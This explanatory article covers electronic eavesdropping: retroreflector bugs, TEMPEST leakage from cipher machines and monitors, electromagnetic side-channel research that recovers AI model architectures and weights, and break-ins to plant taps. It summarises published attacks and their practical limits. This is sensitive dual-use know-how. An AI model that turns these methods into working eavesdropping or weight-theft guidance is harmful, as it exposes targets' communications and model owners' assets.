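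SURLYSPAWN tapped the line that carries data from a keyboard to the computer. It generated a regular on-off signal that sped up or slowed down with the keyboard's data. This signal varied the reflection of the radio beam, and the operator recovered the keystrokes from that reflection. *SURLYSPAWN* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the NSA's claim that the device needed no software on the computer and that someone had to touch the machine only once. A search for malware would therefore miss the device.

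LOUDAUTO did the same job as the Great Seal bug. Its microphone picked up the sound in a room and shifted the timing of the pulses that varied the reflection, which let the operator recover speech. According to the catalog page, reproduced in *LOUDAUTO* (Schneier, 2014), it could pick up speech at normal office volume more than 20 feet from its microphone. The page doesn't include how far away the radar could be. LOUDAUTO had a battery, but it used so little power that the battery would lose more charge from aging than from running the device.

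The catalog lists the processing of the returned signal as still in development for both SURLYSPAWN and LOUDAUTO. Its pages are better evidence that the NSA had working reflectors than that it was routinely using them in 2008 to capture keystrokes or room audio.

### The equipment outside

A portable radar unit called CTX4000 supplied the beam. It transmitted between 1 and 2 gigahertz at up to 2 watts, or up to 1,000 watts with external amplifiers (Schneier, 2014, *CTX4000*). It was nearing the end of its service life, and the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were developing a replacement, PHOTOANGLO, which was supposed to weigh less than 10 pounds and fit in a slim briefcase (Schneier, 2014, *PHOTOANGLO*). PHOTOANGLO would handle a range of frequencies ten times as wide at once as the CTX4000 could, which matters because signals that change faster spread over a wider range.

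The red video signal did not mark where each line and frame of the picture began, so a separate computer had to work this out. One such computer, NIGHTWATCH, could also average up to 65,536 frames (Schneier, 2014, *NIGHTWATCH*). A monitor redraws a still page dozens of times a second. Random noise changes between frames but the page does not, so averaging makes the page stand out. Averaging all 65,536 frames would take about 18 minutes at 60 frames a second. This would help the operator read a document left open, but not a video or a page the user was scrolling.

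### Why the range is short

The signal from a bug with its own radio spreads out as it travels. In open space, its power falls with the square of the distance, so a receiver twice as far away gets one quarter as much.

With a retroreflector, the signal spreads out twice, once on the way to the device and again on the way back. When the transmitter and receiver stand together, the returned power falls with the fourth power of the distance. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, a preprint from researchers in Rennes, France, give the standard radar equation:

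P_r = P_t G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

P_r is the power that comes back, and P_t is the power sent out. G measures how tightly the antennas focus the signal, λ is the wavelength, σ describes how strongly the device reflects, and R is the distance. Doubling R cuts the returned power to one sixteenth.

More transmitter power therefore adds little range. Raising the CTX4000 from 2 watts to 1,000 multiplies its power by 500 but its range by only about 4.7. The same increase would let a one-way signal reach about 22 times as far. Better antennas and averaging help more. Antenna gain, G, is squared in the equation, and in theory, averaging the full 65,536 frames would let NIGHTWATCH read a still page from 16 times as far away as it could with a single frame.

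The equation assumes open space, and walls shorten the range. The receiver also limits range, because a stronger beam causes stronger reflections from walls and furniture and more leakage directly from the transmitting antenna to the receiving one. Beyond some point, these unwanted signals drown out the device's reflection, and adding power doesn't help unless the operator can cancel them.

### What independent researchers have reproduced

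After reading the catalog, Michael Ossmann, an American who designs radio equipment for security researchers, set out to rebuild the reflectors as part of the NSA Playset, a project to recreate the agency's tools with openly available parts. He wanted to show people how easy the devices were to make, according to Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools*. Schneier reported in *Building Retro Reflectors* that by 2014 Ossmann had built working equivalents of RAGEMASTER and SURLYSPAWN that were simpler than he had expected. He used software-defined radio, in which software performs most of the functions that once needed specialized circuits. Ossmann (2015) presented the experiments in *RF Retroflectors, Emission Security and SDR*, a talk at a security conference.

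Ossmann showed that outsiders could carry out this attack, but not under what conditions it would work. Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues measured those conditions with about $5,000 of equipment in *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack* (2018). The table gives their main results and the later result from Rennes, with data rates in megabits (millions of bits) per second.

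| Signal on the cable | Data rate | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pattern, 2018 | 2 | 10 m | 2 of 31 bits wrong, and no signal at 11 m |
| Faster test pattern, 2018 | 10 | 1 m | Readable, but a rate of 20 failed |
| USB keyboard, 2018 | 1.5 | 1.5 m | 96 of 97 characters correct, and none at 2 m |
| Ethernet, 2026 | 100 | 3 m | Fewer than 1 in 10 bits wrong |

Wakabayashi and colleagues give the limits as 10 meters and 10 megabits per second, but these figures come from different tests. The test on a real keyboard is the better guide to an attack, and it worked over less than a sixth of the longest distance. The researchers also had advantages a spy would lack. They laid out the test-pattern cable in a straight line and adjusted the beam's frequency by hand at each distance.

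They explain the failure at 2 meters partly by the inverse-square law, but that law understates the loss for a signal that has to go out and come back. Moving from 1.5 to 2 meters leaves such a signal with about 32 percent of its power, rather than the 56 percent the inverse-square law gives. They expected better software to extend the range.

### Detecting the beam

The beam is the easiest part of the system for a defender to detect. After the discovery in Moscow, the Naval Research Laboratory quickly developed search equipment with a transmitter, a sound source and a receiver. Inspectors could aim a radio beam into a room themselves, play a tone and check whether the reflected signal carried it. But the eavesdroppers might notice the search. The laboratory and the FBI therefore thought it better to wait for the eavesdroppers to turn on their own beam and then use only the receiver, as Bezjian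 had.

The Soviets expected others to copy their invention, so they built a receiver into an ordinary-looking briefcase to detect strong radio signals between 100 megahertz and 12 gigahertz, according to Reuvers and Simons. The receiver could not show where a beam came from, but detecting one was usually enough, because officials could then move or cancel the meeting.

A team that moves its radar to a safer building farther away makes the beam easier to detect at the target. To get the same reflection from twice the distance, the operator needs 16 times the power. Doubling the distance reduces the beam's strength at the target by only three quarters, so the more powerful beam is four times as strong as before when it reaches the room.

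However, a receiver can detect the beam only if both are on at the same time. The inspections that missed the typewriter bugs had the same problem. The radio spectrum is also much more crowded than it was in 1952. The CTX4000's frequencies overlap with those of mobile phones, so a strong signal in that range does not prove that anyone is spying. A constant beam that carries no data would be more suspicious.

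Inspectors can still find these devices when the beam is off, but it is harder. Some detectors send out a radio signal and pick up the distorted echo that transistors and diodes produce, even without power. The Great Seal bug contained neither, so such a detector would have missed it. The newer reflectors contain such parts, but when one is in a cable attached to a computer, the legitimate electronics around it produce the same kind of echo. Inspectors would have to unplug the cable and test it separately, or X-ray it.

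### Digital links and encryption

RAGEMASTER is the most dated of these devices because most new monitors use digital connections such as HDMI and DisplayPort, which carry data much faster than the older retroreflector experiments could read. Errors are also a bigger problem with digital signals. A slightly blurred letter in an analog picture is still readable, but the operator has to recover a digital signal's code correctly before there is any picture.

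Keyboards, SURLYSPAWN's target, have changed less. Many wired models still send data at the slow USB rate used in the 2018 experiment, which showed that such data can be read. Speech is also no harder to pick up than before.

In 2026, Granier and colleagues placed a reflector in a cable for 100-megabit Ethernet, a common standard for wired office networks, and recovered data traveling in one direction between a laptop and a small computer. The experiment reached 125 million symbols a second, compared with only a few million in earlier experiments on digital links. In their clearest example, about 1 percent of the bits were wrong, and the addresses and contents of the message were readable.

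The researchers describe the result in the office as near-complete recovery, which seems generous because they report only that fewer than one bit in ten was wrong. Ethernet sends its data in five-bit groups. If the error rate was close to that limit and the errors were random, about four in ten groups would have contained a mistake, though software could correct some of the errors. The equipment could record only about two milliseconds at a time, or roughly 25 kilobytes of traffic, and the researchers had filled the link with test messages whose contents they knew. Reading a whole document would require continuous recording and fewer errors.

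The setup worked at 3 meters with a clear line of sight, using about 0.02 watts. By the radar equation, it would reach about 9.5 meters with 2 watts and 45 meters with 1,000, if the receiver still worked at those power levels and no walls were in the way. The method does not work directly on gigabit Ethernet, which is now more common. The researchers say that an altered cable could force a gigabit link down to the slower speed, but software at both ends could detect the change.

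Encryption protects network traffic from this kind of spying, because the reflector picks up only what is on the wire. Internal networks still carry some unencrypted traffic, especially on older systems that their owners consider safe because they are isolated. A reflector that picks up keystrokes or speech avoids encryption, as the typewriter bugs did.

All of these devices also need someone to put them in place. Granier and colleagues suggest tampering with a cable during manufacture or delivery, or swapping it during a short visit to the office. In 1945, the Soviets instead hid their bug in a present for the ambassador, which the Americans then hung on the wall.

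## Reading the signals that equipment leaks, from cipher machines to AI chips

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted important teleprinter traffic with Bell Telephone's 131-B2 mixer, a device that combined each character of a message with a random one from a paper tape that operators used only once. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on historical cipher equipment, calls the method "absolutely unbreakable." But a researcher testing a mixer at Bell noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine advanced. When he examined the spikes more carefully, he found he could read the message.

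The story appears in NSA's *TEMPEST*, a secret 1972 article partly declassified in 2007. The Signal Corps, which handled the Army's communications, doubted that anyone could exploit such weak signals outside a laboratory and told Bell to prove that someone could. Bell's engineers moved into a building in New York across the street from the Corps' cipher center, about 80 feet away, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had about 75 percent of the text the center had been encrypting.

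The engineers only listened. They had no implant in the building and aimed no radio beam at it, so the Signal Corps had nothing to find.

### Early attempts to stop the leaks

Bell suggested shielding the machine, filtering the wires that led out of it, and masking its signals with others. Bell built a mixer with shielding and filters, but the enclosure trapped heat and made the machine hard to operate and repair. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around their communications centers. If the mixer stood in the middle, an eavesdropper could still get within about 50 feet, closer than Bell's engineers had been.

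After the war, the military forgot about the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951, when it tested the same mixer and read plain text about a quarter mile away along the signal line. A wire can carry a leaked signal farther than air can, because the energy doesn't spread in every direction. The NSA's predecessor then told signals intelligence units to control the space for 200 feet on all sides or to run at least ten teleprinters at once, so that their signals would mask one another. It chose 200 feet because most stations could control that much space, and it had no evidence that interception failed beyond that distance.

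Every cipher machine the agency tested gave off signals. According to Crypto Museum, the teleprinter equipment used five relays to represent each character, and because they didn't switch at quite the same moment, an eavesdropper could tell which ones had moved. By 1955 engineers had made the relays switch together, which produced one spike per character instead of five. But the height of the spike still varied with the character, and analysts could read that too.

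The machines also leaked information through sound, but a microphone usually had to be in the same room, since even a sheet of paper in the way could spoil the recording. Ordinary soundproofing made eavesdropping easier because it reduced echoes.

Other countries appeared to have made the same discovery. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, even though teleprinters produced less interference. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet from his cipher center. The antenna was gone the next day. One television antenna on the hospital's roof pointed at the center, while all the others pointed toward Tokyo. NSA doesn't say who installed the antennas.

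Peter Wright, the MI5 engineer who worked out how the Great Seal bug functioned, described a British operation of this kind in his 1987 memoir *Spycatcher*. According to Wright, the British could not break the French embassy's best cipher while Britain was trying to join the European Common Market. They tapped the embassy's cable in London and found the plain text as a faint second signal under the encrypted one. It had leaked through the cipher machine onto the line. Wright says Britain read French messages this way from 1960 to 1963. He wrote the book during a dispute with his former employer over his pension, so his account of the operation's success deserves some caution, but the method is plausible because the CIA had seen the same kind of leak in 1951.

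### How repetition helps an eavesdropper

A changing electric current emits radio waves. Digital equipment represents data by switching currents and voltages, so part of what it emits depends on the data. Cables and power lines can act as antennas for these signals. An eavesdropper's receiver also picks up radio stations, other machines and the noise of its own circuits, all of which may be much stronger than the leaked signals.

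If the equipment handles the same data again and again, the eavesdropper can line up the recordings and average out much of the noise, as the NSA's NIGHTWATCH did with video frames. The ratio of signal power to noise power grows with the number of recordings, n. In open space, it also falls with the square of the distance, R:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ n / R²

An eavesdropper who moves twice as far away therefore needs four times as many recordings for the same clarity. This assumes the recordings line up exactly and the noise is random. Walls weaken the signal further, and very close to a chip the field weakens faster with distance than the formula predicts.

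The cipher mixer encrypted each character only once, so Bell's engineers could not average repeated signals to reduce noise. A computer screen repeats its contents many times a second, which makes averaging possible. An AI model's weights stay fixed for as long as a company uses that version, so in principle an attacker could spend weeks recording signals that depend on them.

### Reading a screen

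A common monitor shows 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The cable also carries blank intervals at the end of each line and each frame, which bring the total to 2,200 by 1,125. At 60 frames a second, the computer sends

2,200 × 1,125 × 60 = 148.5 million pixels a second.

This rate is the pixel clock, 148.5 megahertz. Much of the leaked energy is near multiples of it, such as 297 and 445.5 megahertz, so an eavesdropper knows roughly where to tune. Version 1.4 of HDMI, the usual digital connection for monitors, also has only 64 standard screen formats. Once the receiver has matched the timing, software can divide the signal into lines and frames to rebuild the picture. While someone reads a document, each frame is nearly identical to the one before, so averaging the frames makes the text stand out from the noise.

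Wim van Eck gave the first public demonstrations in the 1980s, using the cathode-ray monitors of the time, and published a paper on them in 1985. In the early 2000s, Markus Kuhn at the University of Cambridge showed that flat panels with analog or digital cables leaked as well. Few people could repeat his work because it needed costly special receivers. Software-defined radio changed that, and researchers have since released two free programs for reconstructing what a screen shows.

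Digital cables are harder to read than analog ones. HDMI turns each eight-bit color value into ten bits, chosen partly to reduce the number of switches between 0 and 1, so the signal no longer follows the brightness of the pixel. It sends each bit over a pair of wires with opposite voltages, whose radiation would cancel out if the wires were perfectly matched. In practice, the signal on one wire lags slightly behind the other, so some of it escapes.

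*Deep-TEMPEST* (Fernández, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network to reconstruct the screen image. The equipment was a small software-defined radio, an antenna, an amplifier, filters and a computer. The radio took at most 50 million samples a second, so each sample blended dozens of bits, and no calculation could recover them all. The network instead learned which image was most likely to have produced the signal. The researchers trained it on simulated signals and roughly 900 real recordings from screens showing web pages, scientific papers and other ordinary content.

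Fernández and colleagues measured success by running text-recognition software on the reconstructed image. With the earlier program, the software got about 92 percent of the characters wrong. The best version of the network reduced this to about 30 percent. The researchers expect a person to work out most of the remaining text from context, as the KGB's analysts presumably did with the typewriter intercepts. Context would help much less with a password or a column of figures.

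The result also depended on favorable conditions. The antenna was close to the cable, though the paper gives no exact distance. At a screen resolution it had not been trained on, the network got half the characters wrong in the paper's example. Adding noise to the displayed image, too faint for the user to notice, made most of the text unreadable to the network.

In the latest follow-up, researchers in Brazil have been studying whether someone in the next room could read a voter's choice. In *Pre-Characterization of Electromagnetic Side-Channel Leakage Using Publicly Available Information* (2026), Teodoro, Vieira and Queiroz used the official voting screen, which anyone can view online, to study its signal in advance. In *Coordinated Electromagnetic Side-Channel Attacks for Voter-Ballot Linking* (September 2026), Hyeda, Cardoso and colleagues reconstructed the screen through a masonry wall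 from about 45 centimeters away, using a software-defined radio and an ordinary television antenna. They needed about 10 seconds to find a usable frequency.

Hyeda and colleagues tested conventional monitors instead of real voting machines, which have to meet requirements for electromagnetic protection. They also report no error rate. Their example shows a two-digit vote in large type on a screen whose layout they already knew, which is a much easier target than a page of email.

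Fernández and colleagues cite a longer-range result, a 2020 paper by De Meulemeester, Scheers and Vandenbosch whose title reports eavesdropping on a high-definition display from 80 meters "under realistic circumstances." The method's range depends on the monitor, cables, antenna and surroundings, which accounts for the gap between 45 centimeters and 80 meters.

### Recovering a model's architecture

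AI chips also emit signals that depend on the work they are doing. These signals may reveal a model's architecture (the number, types and sizes of its layers), the inputs users give it, or its weights. Of these, only the weights allow a thief to run the model itself.

The architecture is the easiest of the three to recover. Each type of layer uses the chip's processors and memory in its own pattern, often for milliseconds at a time, so a blurred recording can still show where one layer ends and the next begins.

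Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, built a system called ModelSpy that does this with a radio and antenna small enough to hide in a backpack. They tested it on five consumer Nvidia graphics cards, from the RTX 3060 to the RTX 4060 Ti. The radio received signals near 5 gigahertz, and the software reduced its recordings to 10,000 samples a second. The attacker didn't have to touch the computer or know the model, but did need a neural network trained in advance, preferably on the same type of card.

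ModelSpy labeled 97.6 percent of each recording with the correct layer type and got 94 percent of the layers' settings right, on models it had not seen before. The paper's summary gives these figures alongside a range of 6 meters, but the standard distance in the tests was 1 meter. In separate tests on one card, the share of correct layer labels fell from about 87 percent at 5 meters to 42 percent at 7. By the inverse-square law, the signal's power should drop by only about half between those distances. The software apparently fails quickly once the signal gets close to the noise.

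Walls mattered less than distance. The system still labeled about 96 percent of the recording correctly from the next room, through a concrete wall. A busy Wi-Fi router a meter from the computer lowered accuracy from 97 to 88 percent. Training the system on one generation of card and attacking another reduced average accuracy to about 70 percent.

These percentages are calculated over moments in the recording, which makes the reconstructed design look more accurate than it is. For a ResNet-101 network, which has about a hundred main layers, the reconstructed list of layers still needed corrections equal to about 20 percent of its length. The method also performs poorly on kinds of layer missing from its training data, and an AI company's unpublished designs are the most likely to contain them.

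Much of the work in this kind of attack is collecting the training data for it. In Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, a researcher who used an electromagnetic sensor on an AI chip calls getting the model's "signature" the easy part. Her team then had to compare it with recordings of other models running on the same kind of chip.

Knowing a model's architecture can help a rival, and Xiao and colleagues showed that it helps an attacker craft images that fool the original model. But the architecture alone isn't enough to run that model. When they rebuilt several image classifiers from the leaked signals, the copies performed almost as well as the originals, but only after training on the same data. For a leading language model, that training is the main expense a thief would want to avoid. Many companies also publish the architectures of their open models,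 so an attacker wouldn't need to steal those.

### Recovering the weights

To find a weight, an attacker needs to detect the effect of one small calculation among the many that a chip performs at once. The usual method is to test guesses, since a weight stored in eight bits has only 256 possible values. For each value, the attacker calculates what the chip would produce from a known input and how many bits would flip in the registers that hold the results. Each flip uses a little energy, so the attacker can predict which inputs should produce a stronger signal. The value whose predictions best fit many recordings of the signal is probably the real weight.

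BarraCUDA, an attack published in 2025, worked this way on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots, cameras and similar devices. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the researchers placed a probe near the graphics processor and made about 15 million recordings over 10 days. They recovered weights from a type of layer common in image-recognition models. They already knew the model's architecture and could choose its inputs.

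Several of the same researchers improved the method in 2026. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Kraken*, attacked a newer model, the Jetson Orin Nano, while it used its Tensor Cores. These are the parts of an Nvidia chip that multiply tables of numbers, and large AI models depend on them heavily. One instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once. BarraCUDA had predicted the energy of a single result, and Kraken added up all 16:

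P = HD(a₁, b₁) + HD(a₂, b₂) + … + HD(a₁₆, b₁₆)

Here, a is the old content of a register, b is the new content, and HD is the number of bits that differ between them. The sum matches what the chip does more closely than any one of its terms, so the attack needs fewer recordings. The paper gives the average number of recordings as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. Combining signals from several moments reduced the number needed for one weight to about 10,000.

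Kraken recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, while the largest current models have up to trillions of weights. The researchers placed the probe directly over the bare chip and used an oscilloscope taking 20 billion samples a second, two million times the rate ModelSpy's software worked with. They also set most of the inputs to zero so that each result depended on a single weight.

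In the same paper, the researchers also ran a test from farther away, on an RTX 4090 graphics card running Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model with about a billion weights. They made 2 million recordings with an antenna 1 meter away behind glass. They assumed they already knew seven neighboring weights and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. In three attempts, they ranked the correct value first, fifth and twelfth. They conclude that weights leak at this distance but that exploiting the leak "is not yet practical."

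The search is much larger if the attacker doesn't already know seven of the weights. The chip stores the sum of eight multiplications, so the attacker has to guess one weight together with the combined effect of the other seven. Horvath and colleagues estimate that this takes up to about 2⁴⁴ combinations, or 18 trillion, for each weight. Even that estimate assumes the attacker can hold the other inputs constant, which is hard with a language model because it first converts every word into a fixed list of numbers.

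They suggest a smaller target, the small set of additional weights that many companies train to adapt an open model. A thief would need to steal only those weights. This doesn't help a thief against a company that trained its whole model privately.

The table compares the experiments. It keeps the two parts of Kraken separate because they had very different results.

| Experiment | Device | Distance | What the attacker needed | What leaked |
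|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelSpy (Xiao and colleagues) | Five consumer graphics cards | Up to about 6 m | Training on similar cards, but no access to the computer | Architecture |
| BarraCUDA (in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*) | Jetson Nano | Probe at the chip | Known architecture and chosen inputs | Weights of some layers |
| Kraken, close up (Horvath and colleagues) | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe over the bare chip | Known architecture and chosen inputs | All 288 weights of one layer |
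| Kraken, at a distance (Horvath and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 25 cm to 1 m | Known inputs and seven known weights | Rankings of likely values for single weights |

Power consumption can reveal weights too. *Guess My Weight* (October 2026) uses power measurements to recover a weight stored in the longer 32-bit format. The attack is "profiled," meaning the attacker first studies how known values affect the measurements. *Energon* (2025) examines the power use and temperature of graphics processors for information about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An attacker without a meter on the power supply would need another way to get such readings.

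None of the experiments in the table recovered inputs, which for a chatbot would include its users' questions. Kraken found that the signals from the RTX 4090 changed with the input, but did not reconstruct any text. The recording did show how many tokens the model generated, because each one produced a separate burst. Kraken also cites a 2019 attack by Batina and colleagues that recovered the images fed into a neural network.

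### Why known cases are rare

There are fairly strong reasons to doubt the practical danger. States carried out the known operations, and the published attacks come mostly from researchers who controlled the target. Thieves usually have an easier way in, such as a phishing email, which costs little and doesn't require anyone to go near the target.

Range is the other problem. NSA says that some emissions travel half a mile or more, but also that exploiting them from 200 feet with 1950s instruments was "exceedingly difficult" at best. Detecting a signal is much easier than reading the data in it. In its distant test, Kraken likewise detected an effect of the weights but could not extract a working model.

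Still, the absence of public cases is weaker evidence here than for other kinds of spying, because passive listening leaves no trace. The Americans in Japan learned of a possible operation only because an officer happened to see an antenna. The equipment has also become cheaper and easier to use since van Eck's time, and neural networks now recover text from signals that once looked useless. It seems reasonable to expect more short-range attacks on screens, but the evidence doesn't support expecting the same for stealing a large model's weights through a wall.

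### A hall full of identical chips

The table covers small computers and single graphics cards, whereas a data center may run thousands of chips of the same type in the same room at similar frequencies. This resembles the arrangement in the early 1950s rule about running ten teleprinters together, but on a much larger scale.

Suppose an antenna is 10 meters from the target chip, and 1,000 identical chips are at about the same distance. The target supplies only about a thousandth of the power that the antenna receives from them. Kraken needed 2 million recordings at 1 meter, and the inverse-square law raises this to 200 million at 10 meters. If the other chips behave like random noise and drown out everything else, the number could grow by another factor of 1,000, to 200 billion. At a thousand recordings a second, recovering a single weight with seven known neighbors would take more than six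 years. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that methods would have to improve a great deal before such an attack became useful.

However, the chips might not behave like random noise. Many of them may run copies of the same model, so the signal of each layer could partly survive in the mixture, especially if the chips work in step. They usually handle different requests at different moments, though, which blurs the pattern. A large model is also split across several chips, each doing a different part of the work. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate such signals but leave this for future research. The architecture is therefore more likely than the weights to be readable from outside the hall, but reading even the architecture from there remains untested.

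Masking protects much less against a receiver inside the hall. By the inverse-square law, an antenna 10 centimeters from one chip receives 100 times as much power from it as from an identical chip a meter away. The servers' metal cases and the cooling equipment on the chips would still get in the way. The strongest results in the table required a probe almost on the chip. Kraken warns that removing a powerful graphics card's cooling to make room for a probe could cause the card to overheat and shut down, which would alert its owner.

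## Break-ins to install hardware

Researchers who recovered an AI model's weights had to hold a probe almost against the chip, so a spy who wanted to repeat their work would first have to get into the building. The CIA, which calls secret break-ins "surreptitious entry," had a similar problem in Moscow in the late 1970s. It had been intercepting some calls by radio, and when the Soviets moved them to an underground cable, it sent an officer down a manhole to reach it.

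### Choosing the manhole

The officer, James Olson, tells the story in the Spyscape podcast episode *The Nuclear Superhighway*. In the mid-1970s the CIA's Moscow station picked up a microwave link between the Soviet Ministry of Defense and a nuclear weapons center at Troitsk, outside the city. Microwave transmitters aim a narrow beam from tower to tower, but some of the signal escapes. The signal appeared only during storms, and the podcast's narrator suggests that rain and tin roofs scattered it.

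The Soviets eventually noticed the weakness, but by then the CIA had heard them discussing a safer system. American satellites photographed crews digging a trench along a highway toward Troitsk, laying conduit and installing manholes about every 50 yards. The manholes were the only way to reach the finished cable, and the photographs showed the agency their locations and roughly how the Soviets had built them.

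Accounts differ on some details. *Spycraft* (Peake, 2007), a review of a book co-written by a former head of the CIA's technical service, places the far end of the cable at the Krasnaya Pakhra Nuclear Research Institute, probably the same center under another name. Olson and Peake both call the operation CKTAW. David Hoffman's book *The Billion Dollar Spy* calls it CKELBOW, according to Crose's *CKELBOW Soviet Wiretap*, a public request for CIA records. The request covers 1975 to 1983, while the podcast dates the tap from 1981 to 1985. The podcast's dates are probably more reliable, because Olson was a supervisor at the Moscow station when the tap went in.

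CIA engineers used the satellite pictures to build a replica of the manhole and trench in the United States. Olson and two other candidates practiced on it in the dark, with padlocks, alarms and traps. In one exercise, Olson found the cover screwed down and pried the screws out with a pocketknife. He cut his finger badly, wrapped it in a handkerchief and finished the job, but the examiners failed him for leaving blood at the site.

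### Into the manhole

Olson and his wife Meredith, who also worked for the CIA, arrived in Moscow in 1978. The KGB followed them constantly. On his first trip to the manhole, Olson only opened the cover and took photographs, which CIA headquarters studied for two or three months before approving an entry.

Olson won't say exactly how he lost his followers on the day he went in, but he describes the general method. He and Meredith went out together, and he disappeared for some ordinary reason, such as looking for a stray child. While Meredith kept the KGB's attention, he put on a mask and a Russian worker's clothes, then walked back past the watchers. The narrator suggests that they were on a family picnic that day, which Olson neither confirms nor denies.

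He took a bus about a mile past the manhole and came back across a field, crawling the last couple of hundred yards because the highway was close. If anyone approached, he planned to warn them in Russian about high voltage. He rolled the cover aside and lowered a gas meter, then waited about 20 minutes for it to show the air was safe. At the bottom, about 20 feet down, he stood thigh-deep in water among metal-sheathed cables of different sizes.

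The agency didn't yet know which cable carried the calls it wanted, so Olson put sensors against each cable in turn and recorded samples without piercing the metal. This took about an hour and a half. He then closed the manhole and rejoined his family. He and his wife still had to get the tapes to the embassy, and they worried that the KGB might stage a traffic accident as an excuse to search the car.

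Analysts spent months on the samples. In 1981, technical officers with more experience of installing equipment went back and placed the tap.

### What the tap recorded

The most detailed public description of the device is in a Soviet account reprinted in *Fifty Years of Supporting Operations* (2001), a partly declassified CIA history. The account calls the device "the Mole." This is probably the same tap, because the history labels the account the Soviet version of the CIA's cable tap operation, though it doesn't give the operation's code name.

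A sensor around the cable picked up its signals by electromagnetic induction. The changing current in a wire creates a changing magnetic field, which produces a small copy of the signal in a nearby coil. The officers therefore didn't have to cut the cable or connect anything to its wires. Doing either might have caused a fault that repairmen would investigate. A tape recorder with enough bandwidth for 60 telephone channels stored the signals.

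The tape held about 115 hours, so a recorder running continuously would have filled it in less than five days. The officers probably didn't visit that often, because the KGB watched them too closely. Either the recorder ran only part of the time or the CIA missed many of the calls.

Someone had to collect each full tape and leave an empty one. To make this less dangerous, the device had a small radio. An officer passing nearby could send it a coded signal, and it would reply if nobody had touched the sensor. He would go in only if he got a reply. The check could reveal that someone had disturbed the equipment, but not that the KGB had found it, left it alone and posted people to watch the manhole.

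Olson gives no example of what the tap collected. The narrator says his samples confirmed that the cable carried secret information about weapons.

### How the CIA lost the tap

Olson blames Edward Lee Howard, a CIA officer who learned about the tap while training for a post in Moscow. According to *America's Soviet Sweetheart*, a review of Hoffman's book, the agency fired Howard after he failed several lie detector tests. Olson says Howard then told the KGB where the tap was, out of resentment.

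Howard later turned up in Moscow, where the Soviets granted him asylum. He claimed to be a fall guy, according to Spyscape's *Edward Lee Howard*. His training and flight make Olson's version more likely, but they don't prove that the KGB first heard of the tap from him. American accounts also blame Howard for the loss of Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet engineer who spied for the CIA, though Peake blames a second CIA officer, Aldrich Ames, as well.

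The agency had restricted knowledge of the tap to a short list of people. But diplomatic postings end, so a device that needs visits for years needs new officers to make them, and the agency has to tell each replacement where the device is. Howard did not need to go near the manhole to give the tap away.

### The bug in the State Department

In the summer of 1999, FBI agents in Washington noticed Stanislav Gusev, a Russian diplomat who had been in the country only since March, hanging around the State Department. Sometimes he sat on a bench, and at other times he moved his car between parking spaces and fed the meters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Spying Game Returns With an Old-Fashioned Bug*.

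The agents filmed Gusev and concluded that he was operating a listening device. One of the investigators says in a first-person account published by CNN (2017) that detection equipment then pointed to the seventh floor, and a team went in at two in the morning to find the exact spot. The bug was a small battery-powered transmitter inside a piece of chair rail, the wooden strip that keeps chairs from scuffing a wall. The investigators believed equipment in Gusev's car switched it on by radio.

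Routine inspections had found nothing, according to a December 1999 press report archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999). If Gusev could turn the bug off, it may have been silent during the inspections. A detector that finds silent electronics is effective but slow, according to the International Spy Museum, which makes it impractical for searching a whole headquarters but much more useful once somebody has identified the right floor.

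The FBI left the bug in place for several months to build a case, according to Nextgov's *Details emerging on high-tech State bugging* (1999). On December 8, agents stopped Gusev on the sidewalk. He had diplomatic immunity, so they released him to the Russian embassy. The government gave him ten days to leave, according to *Press Statement by James B. Foley, Deputy Spokesman* (1999), issued the same day.

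### How the bug got in

Whoever planted the bug had to copy a particular piece of wood and match the paint. The FBI's Neil Gallagher told CBS News that someone had to survey the room, have the device made and then return to install it. In WTOP's *Anatomy of a Russian attack* (2017), an investigator named Booth said the Russians must have been alone in the room at least two or three times. He said the case was still open and that people still argued about it.

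Russian diplomats may have planted the bug themselves, or an employee or contractor may have planted it or let somebody into the room. Until August 1999, the State Department let foreign visitors walk its corridors without an escort. It had tried requiring escorts in 1998 but dropped the rule after six days because senior officials complained, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 106-565*. Booth said the lax rules might explain how the Russians got into the room but didn't prove that they had planted the bug.

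Without an escort rule, people also had little reason to record where visitors went. Investigators therefore lacked much of the evidence that could have shown who brought the bug, and they could not even tell when it had arrived.

This also makes the damage hard to estimate. Investigators set out to interview attendees of 50 to 100 meetings held in the room, according to a Time article reposted by Advanced Electronic Security Company, a bug-detection firm. A bureau for oceans, the environment and science controlled the room, but officials also rehearsed presentations for the secretary of state there. David Carpenter, the department's head of diplomatic security, told Congress that people had held sensitive discussions in the room but that there was no sign that highly classified information had been lost, according to The Moscow Times. That assessment depended partly on knowing which meetings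 the Russians could have heard.

### The CIA's embassy burglars

The CIA had a unit for breaking into other countries' embassies. It was officially called the Special Operations Division, but its members called it the Shop. The journalist David Wise interviewed 25 people about it, including more than a dozen former CIA officers, for Smithsonian Magazine's *The CIA Burglar Who Went Rogue* (2012). The agency declined to comment. Much of the detail comes from Douglas Groat, a lock picker who took part in or planned 60 missions and later went to prison after a dispute with the CIA. He had reason to exaggerate the agency's mistakes, but its inspector general at the time told Wise that Groat's complaint about poor planning had merit.

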